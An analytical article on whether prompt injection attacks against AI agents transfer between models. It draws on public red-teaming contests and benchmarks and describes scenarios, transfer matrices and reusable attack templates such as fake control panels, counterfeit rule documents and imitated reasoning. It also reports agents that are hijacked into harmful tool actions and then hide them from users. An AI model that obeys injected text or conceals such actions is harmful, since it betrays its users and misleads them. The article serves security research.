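# Do Human-Written Prompt Injections Transfer Between AI Models? Evidence from Public Red-Teaming Competitions

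## What does it mean for an injection attack to transfer between models?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which someone writes text that makes the model act against the instructions of the company operating the software or the person using it. It has become a practical worry with the spread of AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running commands or clicking in a browser. An attacker who steers an agent can use its tools. Since 2025, companies and government institutes have paid members of the public to attack agents in simulated settings. These contests test models from many developers side by side, so they also help show whether a text that hijacks one developer's model will hijack another's. When it does, researchers call the attack transferable.

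Suppose a user asks an AI assistant that can read and archive email to summarize the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, tells any AI system reading it to archive a note from the dentist and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant does so, the user gets a summary that doesn't mention the dentist and has no reason to look further. This is an indirect injection because the attacker never talked to the assistant and only planted text where it would read it. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's AI service agent into a refund that the shop's rules forbid. A jailbreak is a related attack in which a prompt makes a model produce harmful output that its developer trained it to refuse. The email example is different because archiving a message is an ordinary task for an email assistant, and only the source of the request makes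 it an attack.

### Success rates and transfer rates

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts it includes, and the contests below do not all count attempts the same way.

The source model is the one an attack first succeeded against, and the target model is the one on which somebody later tries the same text in the same scenario. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful against the source that also succeed against the target. A transfer matrix is a table of these rates, with sources as rows and targets as columns. Its diagonal, where source and target are the same model, holds the rerun rates, meaning the share of successful attacks that succeed again on the same model. Rerun rates can be below 100% because a model's replies usually involve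 some random sampling and a contest accepts an attack after one success, so some winning attacks fail on a second try.

Suppose contestants make 1,000 attempts on each of three invented models. They beat model A 10 times, model B 30 times and model C 60 times, for ASRs of 1%, 3% and 6%. The organisers keep all 100 winning attacks and run each of them once on every model:

| Source of the attacks | Succeed on A | Succeed on B | Succeed on C |
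|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 attacks) | 6 (60%) | 7 (70%) | 8 (80%) |
| B (30 attacks) | 3 (10%) | 18 (60%) | 15 (50%) |
| C (60 attacks) | 0 (0%) | 12 (20%) | 42 (70%) |

Attacks written for B transfer to C 50% of the time (15 out of 30), which is close to B's rerun rate of 60%. Attacks on A transfer to C 80% of the time, but attacks on C never transfer to A, so a transfer rate between A and C is meaningful only if it specifies the direction.

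The matrix also has more than one valid average. The six off-diagonal cells average 38%. Weighting every trial equally instead gives 45 successes in 200 trials, or 22.5%, because the 60 attacks that beat C transfer poorly and account for many of the trials.

### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan, a security company, organised the two contests that supply most of the data on transfer. The company also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), so it has commercial ties to developers whose models it ranks.

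The Agent Red Teaming (ART) challenge ran on the company's platform, Gray Swan Arena, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper in which Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported the results. Participants attacked 22 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral without knowing which model was which.

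Each model ran inside 44 scenarios, which Gray Swan released in four weekly waves. A scenario had an agent with written rules, some simulated tools and a goal for the attacker. ART included both direct and indirect injection. In one direct scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that had access to 100 patients' records and a rule to open only the current user's. The contestant chatted with it as a user and had to obtain another patient's records. In one indirect scenario, the agent was a calendar assistant looking up local events, and the contestant could write only the description of one event in the search results.

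A computer program judged attempts that had to trigger a particular tool call, while three language models voted on attempts whose success depended on wording. Contestants who disagreed with a judgment could appeal, as a last resort to a person at the UK institute.

In ART, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.5%. Gray Swan (2025) computed each model's attack success rate (ASR) as total breaks divided by total chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on had the lowest rate, 1,613 breaks in 110,089 chats (1.47%), and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, 4,951 in 76,228 (6.49%). Yet *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports an average ASR of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. Every per-model rate is below 6.5%, so no average of them can reach 12.7%, and the reported averages must use a different count or weighting.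 They support the claim that indirect attacks did better than direct ones in ART, but they would be misleading as estimates of the chance that a given attempt succeeds.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, first held in late 2025, dropped direct attacks. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2%. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Four scenarios were a pilot, so the reported results cover the other 37. The three models that could not read images were tested on only 29 of those.

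Each attempt was a single injection, and the attacker could not follow up if the agent refused. Other conditions favoured the attacker. Contestants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which few real attackers can. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models, and by default ran the models without extended reasoning, so the contest mostly measured the models without added protections.

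The IPI Arena is most distinctive in how it defined success. The agent had to carry out the harmful action, and its visible reply had to conceal that anything was wrong. In one scenario, a shopping assistant asked to post a five-star review had to post a one-star review instead and tell the user that the five-star review was up. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply after being shown the conversation without the attacker's text.

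This rule lowers the measured rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives an ASR of 8.5%. An agent that obeys the injected text but mentions it to the user counts as having resisted. Likewise, the transfer matrix counts an attack as a failure if the second model takes the action but doesn't hide it. Transfer rates from the IPI Arena therefore measure hijacking and concealment together, and understate how often hijacking alone transfers.

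| | ART challenge | IPI Arena (first contest) |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Kind of injection | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 (4 of them a pilot) |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Must the reply hide the attack? | Not as a general rule | Yes |
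| Fixed attack set | 4,700 | 2,679 |

Gray Swan has since repeated the IPI contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Kahn reported that Gray Swan opened its largest round yet, IPI Black, on 20 October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection and new scenarios each week until 2 November. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, contestants in that round attack production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and coordinates its use of tools. Because each successful attack is against a model and its harness together, the success rates will not be directly comparable with those of 2025.

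### From contest to fixed attack set

Rerunning 1.8 million attempts on every model is impractical, so transfer tests use a smaller set of attacks that have already worked at least once. Each contest produced such a set.

For ART, Gray Swan first rechecked the successful submissions with a stricter judge, a language model instructed to give the lower score when in doubt. The contest's own judges had accepted some questionable attacks. In one scenario, contestants had to make the agent write in French, which its rules forbade, and one succeeded by asking for the word "week-end" a hundred times over. From the remaining submissions, the organisers drew up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The set holds 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (22 models, 44 scenarios), so almost every combination has all five and the models contribute in nearly equal numbers.

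The IPI set was built in a similar way, with near-duplicates removed and at most nine attacks kept per combination, but not every combination reached that limit. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, which contestants rarely beat. Most of the set consists of attacks that beat the weaker models, much as most of the invented set above came from model C.

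The organisers then replayed the ART set on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest, and the IPI set on all 13 contest models plus two others. In ART, they cut each recorded conversation back to the attacker's last message and had the target model continue from there. Many contestants had needed several turns to overcome an agent's resistance. In those cases, the earlier replies came from a different model and may contain concessions that the target would not have made. The IPI attacks avoid this problem because they are single-shot.

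Gray Swan has published only 95 of the IPI attacks, all of which worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but did not transfer to any closed model. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and the UK and US government institutes received all of the attacks. The policy is sensible because attacks that don't work on commercial products are the safest to publish, but it prevents outside researchers from recomputing the transfer matrix from the public files.

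### Why a score on a fixed set is a transfer rate

Now let a fourth invented model, D, come out a year after the contest. The organisers run the 100 stored attacks on it, and 20 succeed: 5 of the 10 that first beat A, 6 of the 30 that beat B and 9 of the 60 that beat C. A developer would report this as "an attack success rate of 20%". But no contestant ever attacked D. Every one of the 20 successes is an attack written against some other model, so the 20% is a transfer rate, pooled over all the sources in the set. Written out, with n for the number of attacks from a source and N for the size of the set,

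score of D = sum over sources of (n / N) × (transfer rate from that source to D)

which here is 0.1 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.6 × 15% = 20%. If the set had drawn equally on A, B and C, the same model with the same weaknesses would have scored 28%. The mix of sources is part of the score.

Models that took part in the contest are tested partly on attacks chosen for having beaten them. Model A fails on 9 of the 100 attacks, but 6 of those 9 had already beaten it in the contest, and it fails on only 3 of the 90 attacks taken from other models. For consistency, the IPI organisers counted each model's own attacks when they computed scores, which raises the attack success rates of models that took part relative to newcomers. Gemini 3 Pro, a newcomer, had an attack success rate of 16% on the IPI set, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took part. This bias can explain only a little of that gap. Even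 if all 344 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own attacks had worked again, the remaining 2,335 would still have succeeded about 37% of the time.

The same figures show why a fixed-set score is not comparable to a contest ASR. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the contest includes all of the participants' failed attempts, while its 45% on the fixed set covers only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model.

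Fixed sets of attacks are becoming a standard way to rate new models. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker of AI hazards that includes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports second-hand figures for a later Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It puts the probability of a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% over 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% over 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that set came from earlier contests, as the 2025 sets did, these are mostly rates at which old attacks transfer to new models. They don't show how long Opus 5 would resist contestants who had a few weeks, a prize and access to Opus 5 for practice.

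## How often did attacks on one developer's model work on another's?

A score on a fixed attack set pools attacks from every source model, so it doesn't show whether attacks on one developer's model work on another's. To measure that, the organisers of both contests sorted the replays by source and target model. In both contests, attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on many others. In the IPI Arena, where the organisers reported more of the individual rates, attacks that beat weak models almost never worked on the most resistant ones.

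### The heat map from the ART challenge

The ART organisers published their transfer matrix as a heat map of twelve source models against twelve target models. They replayed the attacks with sampling randomness set to its minimum where a model allowed it, left reasoning models at their default effort, and had OpenAI's o4-mini judge the results. Running the models cost about $1,000, so a real attacker with a stock of working attacks could afford to try them on many models.

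Attacks that worked on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest transfer rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the lowest ASR in the contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that attacks on robust models tend to work on less robust ones, so transfer can serve as a rough measure of an attack's strength. The case of o3 is less clear. It joined the contest late, which the organisers warn may have inflated its ASR. By then contestants already had attacks that worked on other models. If they tried those on o3 first, the attacks credited to o3 would transfer well however robust it was.

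Attacks written for other models worked most often on o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In the contest itself, attacks written for Llama had also succeeded more often than those written for any other model.

The organisers also found that attacks transfer well between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. They attribute this to shared weaknesses. That may be right, but two equally robust models would probably fall to many of the same attacks whoever built them. Isolating the effect of a common developer would require comparing these pairs with unrelated models of similar robustness, and the organisers don't report such a comparison.

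Zou (2025), one of the contest's organisers, put the overall result at "15 to 50% transfer, depending on the model" in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest. He didn't say whether the rate varied by source model or by target model. Either way, The Decoder's claim in *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* that attacks on one model "usually work on others too" is too strong, since the range ends at 50%.

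Zou concluded from this 15 to 50% range that an injection that works in the wild probably affects other people's agents too. That is too strong for a single try with one injection, but it holds for an attacker who has several. Ten attacks that each have a 15% chance would succeed at least once about 80% of the time if their outcomes were independent, and somewhat less often if the same model tends to resist all ten.

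The replays of the whole ART set support this version of the claim. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the two models not in the contest, showed the same pattern.

### The IPI Arena matrix, source by source

The IPI Arena matrix covers 13 source models and 15 targets, and its organisers reported more of the individual rates. The table shows the rows they described in most detail. Each attack was replayed once per target, and success still required concealment.

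| Source of the attacks | Attacks in the set | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | 12–69%, counting Opus |
| GPT-5.1 | 109 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every one |
| GPT-5 | 163 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Grok 4 | 182 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

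The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, and on one of them 81% of the time. Attacks that beat any other model transferred much less well. But 44 attacks is a small sample, so a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Dziemian (2026) concluded in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, the organisers' announcement of the results, that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". This is too strong for a single attack, because more than half of the Opus attacks failed on the target with the 44% rate. The claim does hold for somebody who has all 44 attacks, since a large share of them worked on each of the other models.

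Those 44 attacks took many attempts to find, though. Contestants succeeded about once in 200 attempts against Opus and about once in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who knows that the victim uses Gemini 2.5 Pro would do better to attack Gemini directly. Developing attacks on Opus is useful mainly to someone who doesn't know which model the victim uses, or who wants one text to work on many victims at once.

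Of the attacks on other models, only those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus more than 10% of the time. Their success rate on Opus was presumably 12%, the lowest in Sonnet's range, since Opus was the hardest target. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are evidence against the shared developer being the reason. Haiku comes from the same developer and was nearly as hard to beat in the contest (an ASR of 1.3%, against 1.0% for Sonnet), but attacks on it succeeded against Opus at most 10% of the time.

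GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, from OpenAI and xAI, have similar rows. Attacks on these models worked more than 10% of the time on every target except Opus, where the rate was between 1 and 5%. The targets above 10% include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two of the most resistant models in the contest.

Attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B varied most in how well they transferred. They succeeded 25 to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Sonnet and 0% on Opus. For most source models, transfer depends on the target, so a general statement that attacks often transfer, such as Gray Swan made about ART, is true of some pairs of models and false of others. Attacks on Opus often work on other models, and attacks on one weak model often work on another, but attacks on non-Claude models very rarely work on Opus.

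The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, reported in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, "but not the other way around". This describes the extremes well, but in the middle of the matrix, attacks transfer in both directions, at different rates, between Sonnet and each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

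### Totals by target

Pooling all the sources gives each target's score on the whole set.

| Target model | Attacks in the set that succeeded | In the contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B (Alibaba) | 53% | Yes |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | 51% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), without extended reasoning | 35% | No |
| Kimi K2 with extended reasoning | 30% | Yes |
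| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 16% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.5% | Yes |

The two versions of Kimi K2 cannot read images, so the organisers ran them on 2,449 attacks instead of 2,679.

Attacks that had beaten models other than Opus and Sonnet worked against Opus about 1% of the time at most, compared with 2.5% for the full set. The 2.5% rate means about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus worked again, giving at least 22 successes, and the 150 that had beaten Sonnet gave at least 18 more. That leaves at most 27 successes from the other 2,485 attacks.

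These totals mostly follow the order of the contest, except that Qwen and Nova 1 Premier did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the replays. In the contest, attacks succeeded far more often against Gemini than against any other model. Much of that poor result came from scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attempts against Gemini succeeded, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where it called tools. The stored set limits how many attacks each combination of model and scenario can contribute, so one very weak area counts for less in the replays than it did in the contest.

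Developers have since replaced most of these models, but success rates still vary widely between targets. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates within 15 attempts for more of the models current in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest rate. Others include Claude Sonnet 5 at 5.9%, Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, at 43.9%. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. These figures cannot be compared with the one-shot replays of 2025. They also aren't broken down by source model, so they don't show whether attacks still transfer mainly in one direction between the newer models.

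### One ladder of difficulty, or different kinds of failure?

There are two natural explanations of the one-way pattern, and they make different predictions about the cells of the matrix.

The simpler is that all models stand on one ladder. Suppose every attack has a strength and every model has a resistance on the same scale, and that an attack succeeds when its strength exceeds the resistance. Any attack that beats a strong model then also beats every weaker one, so transfer down the ladder should be close to complete. Transfer up the ladder should be lower, but not zero. If contestants used the same mix of attacks on both models, then

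transfer rate from the weaker model to the stronger = ASR of the stronger / ASR of the weaker

because the attacks that beat the stronger model are a subset of those that beat the weaker. For example, the contest ASRs were 0.5% for Opus and 1.3% for Haiku, so the ladder predicts that about 38% of Haiku's attacks would also beat Opus.

Chance can lower this figure, because an attack that beat Opus once doesn't always beat it again, but there is a limit. On a ladder, every attack is at least as likely to beat Haiku as to beat Opus, so the transfer rate cannot fall below Opus's ASR divided by Haiku's, multiplied by Opus's rerun rate. That rerun rate was at least 50%, so the minimum for Haiku's attacks is 19%.

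The organisers suggested the other explanation, that models at different levels of robustness fail in different ways. In their view, an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, which nearly all models share. Attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler tricks that fail against a well-trained model no matter how often people try them. Both explanations predict that attacks on robust models will transfer widely to weaker ones. Unlike the first, this one predicts almost no transfer in the other direction, a sharp break between strong and weak models instead of a gradual decline, and different techniques behind the successes at each level.

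The next table compares several cells with the ladder's predictions. The right-hand column gives the range from the floor to the ratio of ASRs.

| Attacks from | Replayed on | Observed | Predicted by a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Every other model | 44–81% | At least Opus's rerun rate (50% or more) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Probably 12% | 25–50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% or less | 19–38% |
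| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% or less | 3–6% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | At least 3% |

The Opus row fits the prediction. Its lowest cell is slightly under the predicted minimum, but with 44 attacks that gap could easily be chance. The Gemini cell is also compatible with the prediction, although an upper limit of 10% is a weak test. The other three cells are lower than predicted. For Qwen, whose contest ASR cannot have exceeded Gemini's 8.5%, the ladder predicts at least eight successes from 276 attacks, but a rate that rounds to 0% means at most one.

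The order of the models fits a ladder of robustness, but attacks transfer to the most robust model less often than the ladder predicts. This shortfall would suggest that the models fail in different ways if each had faced the same mix of attacks, but there are good reasons to doubt that they did. Contestants who kept failing against Opus may have written stronger attacks for it than they needed for Haiku, which would raise Opus's attack success rate and therefore the predicted transfer rate.

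The scenarios also differ between the rows. Contestants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Qwen's 276 stored attacks, with at most nine per scenario, must come from at least 31 scenarios. Many of these attacks therefore target scenarios in which nobody beat Opus, so some of the apparent difference between attack texts could come from differences between the scenarios.

Two other findings fit a single scale of robustness better than they fit separate kinds of failure. Attacks that worked on more robust models also succeeded more often against nearly every target, weak or strong. The organisers saw this trend even among the most resistant models (the Claude and GPT families and Grok 4), where there would be little trend if robustness came in sharply separated levels. When they sorted the contest attempts by technique, imitating the model's own reasoning was among the most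 successful against OpenAI, Claude and open-weight models. But the open-weight models were also vulnerable to some techniques that did not rank highly overall, so the sorting only partly supports the organisers' account.

The requirement to hide the attack is another reason models can't be ranked on a single scale of resistance. How well a model resists hijacking doesn't reliably predict how often it conceals the harmful action once hijacked. When Nova 1 Premier took the harmful action, it hid the fact in 33% of cases. Nova 2 Lite, a more robust model overall, did so in 38%, Opus in 24%, and Haiku in 42%.

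### A test in which every model faced the same attacks

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from outside Gray Swan, avoids the problem of unequal attack mixes by testing each of six models on the same 630 combinations of task and injection. They pair 18 ordinary tasks, such as checking a calendar or reading email on copies of six popular websites, with 35 injection templates based on known persuasion techniques and known ways of manipulating language models. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button, whether or not the agent hid this.

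GPT-5 was the most resistant model, with an ASR of 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the least, with 43%. The injections that beat GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, including 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 88.8% on DeepSeek-R1. If the models failed independently, those last two rates would equal the targets' own ASRs, 20% and 43%. The large difference is direct evidence that failures are correlated between models from different developers. Different models faced different attacks in the contests, so the contest data don't allow such a clean comparison.

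Injections that beat DeepSeek-R1 worked on the other models 39.1% of the time on average. If the models failed independently, the rate would be about 21%, the average ASR of the other five models. A perfect ladder would give about 50%, by the same ratio of ASRs as above. The actual rate is somewhat closer to the ladder figure. Korgul and colleagues describe the injections that beat the strongest model as an "approximate subset" of those that beat weaker ones, which fits the finding that about a tenth of the injections that beat GPT-5 failed on each of the two models named above.

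Some results depart from the ladder. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest ASR, 17%, but it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. Its low ASR may partly reflect an agent that gets stuck before it can click anything, in which case a ladder built from ASRs would overstate its resistance. The models were also vulnerable to different kinds of persuasion. Appeals to what other people do and appeals to consistency worked most often against GPT-5, appeals to authority against DeepSeek-R1, and offers of a favour in return against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

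This evidence suggests that a single ranking of models by robustness is a good first approximation when every model faces the same prepared texts. It is less accurate for the contests, where people rewrote their attacks until they worked on a particular model and could find weaknesses specific to that model. Neither set of results requires us to assume that robust models fail in a different way from weaker ones.

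Replaying each of Qwen's 276 attacks many times on Opus, with small changes of wording, would test the two explanations more directly. A few attacks should eventually succeed if the models differ only in how robust they are, but none should if Opus is immune to the kind of attack that works on Qwen. The organisers ran each attack once, and no successes in 276 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%.

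## Do the same attack texts work across models and tasks?

The transfer tests kept each attack in the scenario its author wrote it for. A text that also works on other tasks would be more useful to an attacker, who could use nearly the same wording against a shopping assistant and a coding agent. Researchers call this a universal attack. The attacker changes only a few words of a template, such as the harmful action. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, contestants in the ART challenge tailored most of their attacks to one scenario and one model, but a significant subset worked across several of each with minimal changes. The organisers of both contests searched for universal attacks in similar ways.

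### How the organisers found near-identical attacks

First, a small language model turned each successful attack into a vector of 768 numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Both contests used the same model for this. ART covered only single-message attacks.

The organisers then measured how similar two attacks a and b are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

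similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The organisers then linked every pair of attacks whose similarity exceeded a threshold, which was 0.9 in ART and 0.8 in the IPI Arena. They grouped attacks that were linked directly or through other attacks, and treated each group as one template.

Two attacks on the same scenario may look alike only because both mention, for example, the price of insulin. ART therefore linked only attacks on different scenarios. Its chart shows only groups that cover at least five scenarios and at least two models, with an average similarity above 0.9. The IPI organisers kept groups that cover at least three scenarios.

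Suppose four winning attacks, P, Q, R and S, come from four different scenarios. P and Q have a similarity of 0.93, Q and R of 0.85, and P and R of 0.78, while S scores below 0.6 with all the others. A threshold of 0.9 gives one group, P and Q. A threshold of 0.8 adds R through its similarity to Q, although P and R fall below the threshold.

This chaining is the main risk of a low threshold. If two attacks each have a similarity to a third exactly at the threshold t, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2t² − 1, which is 0.62 for ART's threshold and 0.28 for the IPI Arena's. Longer chains can connect texts that are even less similar. A high threshold misses templates that attackers reworded heavily from one task to the next. Chaining doesn't seem to have gone far in the IPI Arena, where the average similarity within groups was between 0.83 and 0.99, though three of its five groups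 would fail ART's requirement of an average above 0.9.

No similarity threshold guarantees that two texts have the same effect. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a 2026 contest that Lambda, a cloud-computing company, ran with the University of California, Berkeley. About 9% of them had a similarity of at least 0.95 to a failed attack, often differing by a single word. Lambda attributes the different outcomes to the wording, but some may be due to chance, since an attack that succeeds once can fail when rerun.

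The grouping also covers only attacks that succeeded. It shows where a template has worked at least once, but not how often it failed.

### The templates that turned up

The ART organisers' example of a universal attack is a template with a slot for any harmful request. It made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the scenarios they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45%. It succeeded in 33% of scenarios on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The test probably covered fewer than the contest's 44 scenarios, because no whole number out of 44 rounds to 58%.

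These success rates are more informative about the template than a list of the places where it once worked. They show that one text can work on many tasks and on models from three developers. They are weaker evidence about resistant models, because the example includes no model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest ASR in the contest.

The IPI Arena's search produced five groups.

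| Type of template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Average similarity | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional simulation with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.92 | 1 |
| A formal document that claims to replace the agent's rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| A visually prominent list of supposedly overriding rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 |
| An invented scheme of ethical modes for interpreting rules | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 |
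| Harmless text that turns into malicious commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.85 | 9 |

The largest group's 63 attacks cover 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 of the 13 models. They can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of those scenarios and models, so they don't show that the template worked on all nine models in all 21 scenarios. The model count also doesn't show whether the four missing models are the most resistant, which matters more than how many are missing.

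The five groups together contain 117 attacks, which is 1.4% of the contest's 8,648 successes, or 4.4% of the 2,679 stored attacks if the organisers searched only those. Either way, templates that contestants reused almost word for word across three or more scenarios account for a small part of the successes. They mattered more against some models than others. Successes against the open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time contestants discovered widely applicable templates.

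The share is much larger if attacks count as the same when they use the same method of persuasion. Lambda sorted its winning attacks into ten clusters on this basis, and four of them contained 664 attacks, or 46%. Attacks from each of the four won in several scenarios, and together they covered 14 of the contest's 21. For example, an invented record of prior approval worked on an agent that handled expense claims and on another that reordered industrial supplies. Attacks from each of the other six clusters won in only one scenario.

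All the defending agents in that contest ran on the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, so these results measure transfer between tasks, not between models. The team rankings also changed when the organisers moved from public scenarios to unseen ones. A team whose attacker chose specialised attacks for each type of scenario fell by at least 13 places, while a team with a general set of methods rose by at least 13. Two teams are weak evidence, but this is the result one would expect if general methods carry over to new tasks.

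### What follows from one author per template?

Dziemian presents the simulation template as "a universal attack" and as evidence of a structural weakness in how language models process instructions. CAISI is more cautious and writes that universal attacks worked across models "potentially by exploiting shared underlying weaknesses". One contestant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, and each of the next three groups also had a single author (see the contributors column), which limits what the groups can show.

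This doesn't undermine the finding that very similar texts worked on models from different developers. Anthropic had three models in the contest, OpenAI and Amazon had two each, and every other developer had one. Any nine of the 13 models must therefore come from at least five developers, regardless of who wrote the attacks.

A group's breadth is less impressive when one person wrote all its attacks, because a persistent contestant can produce a broad group with an ordinary template. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of all activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each. At the contest's average success rate of 3.2%, the largest group's 63 successes would take about 2,000 attempts, so one contestant could have produced them by trying a template that worked no better than average on one model and scenario after another.

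The simulation template may still have worked much better than average, but we can't tell without knowing how often it failed. The closest available figure is for all 9,263 attempts that presented the task as a simulation, a game or fiction. Of these, 3.7% succeeded, only slightly above average. That category includes many other texts, so it shows only that the fictional framing gives little advantage by itself.

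Independent rediscovery would be better evidence of a general weakness, since many people are unlikely to arrive at the same text by chance. The fifth group comes closest, with nine contributors and nine models, but it covers only three scenarios, the minimum for inclusion. The organisers also warn that contestants may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same published techniques. In that case, the similarity would partly reflect what attackers had read.

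A more direct test would have someone other than the author run each template a fixed number of times in every scenario on every model, and publish the failures too. ART's example with the slot is a small step in this direction.

### Do model families have different weak points?

A strategy, such as claiming authority, is broader than a template because contestants can express it in many different texts. To compare strategies, the IPI organisers had one language model describe those in each submission. They then used other models to condense more than 150,000 descriptions into a short list, which they checked by hand. The final list has 27 strategies, and the average attempt uses about four of them.

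These strategies had surprisingly similar success rates, and 24 of the 27 had an ASR between 3.0% and 4.3%. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest ASR, 4.3% over 13,878 attempts, followed by telling the model to stop thinking critically at 4.1%. The order of the first few strategies could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the top figure is about 0.3 percentage points even if all attempts were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because some contestants used one strategy repeatedly.

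The top three strategies differ between model families, although imitated reasoning is on every family's list. Fake markers of a boundary between parts of the conversation were more effective against OpenAI's models and Claude, while other strategies took their place against the open-weight models. The organisers suggest that each family may have its own weak points. This is plausible, but the top-three lists are weak evidence for it because the overall success rates are so close.

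The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the developer. The organisers also listed the top three strategies separately for tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared on more than one of these lists, so they overlap less than the lists by model family.

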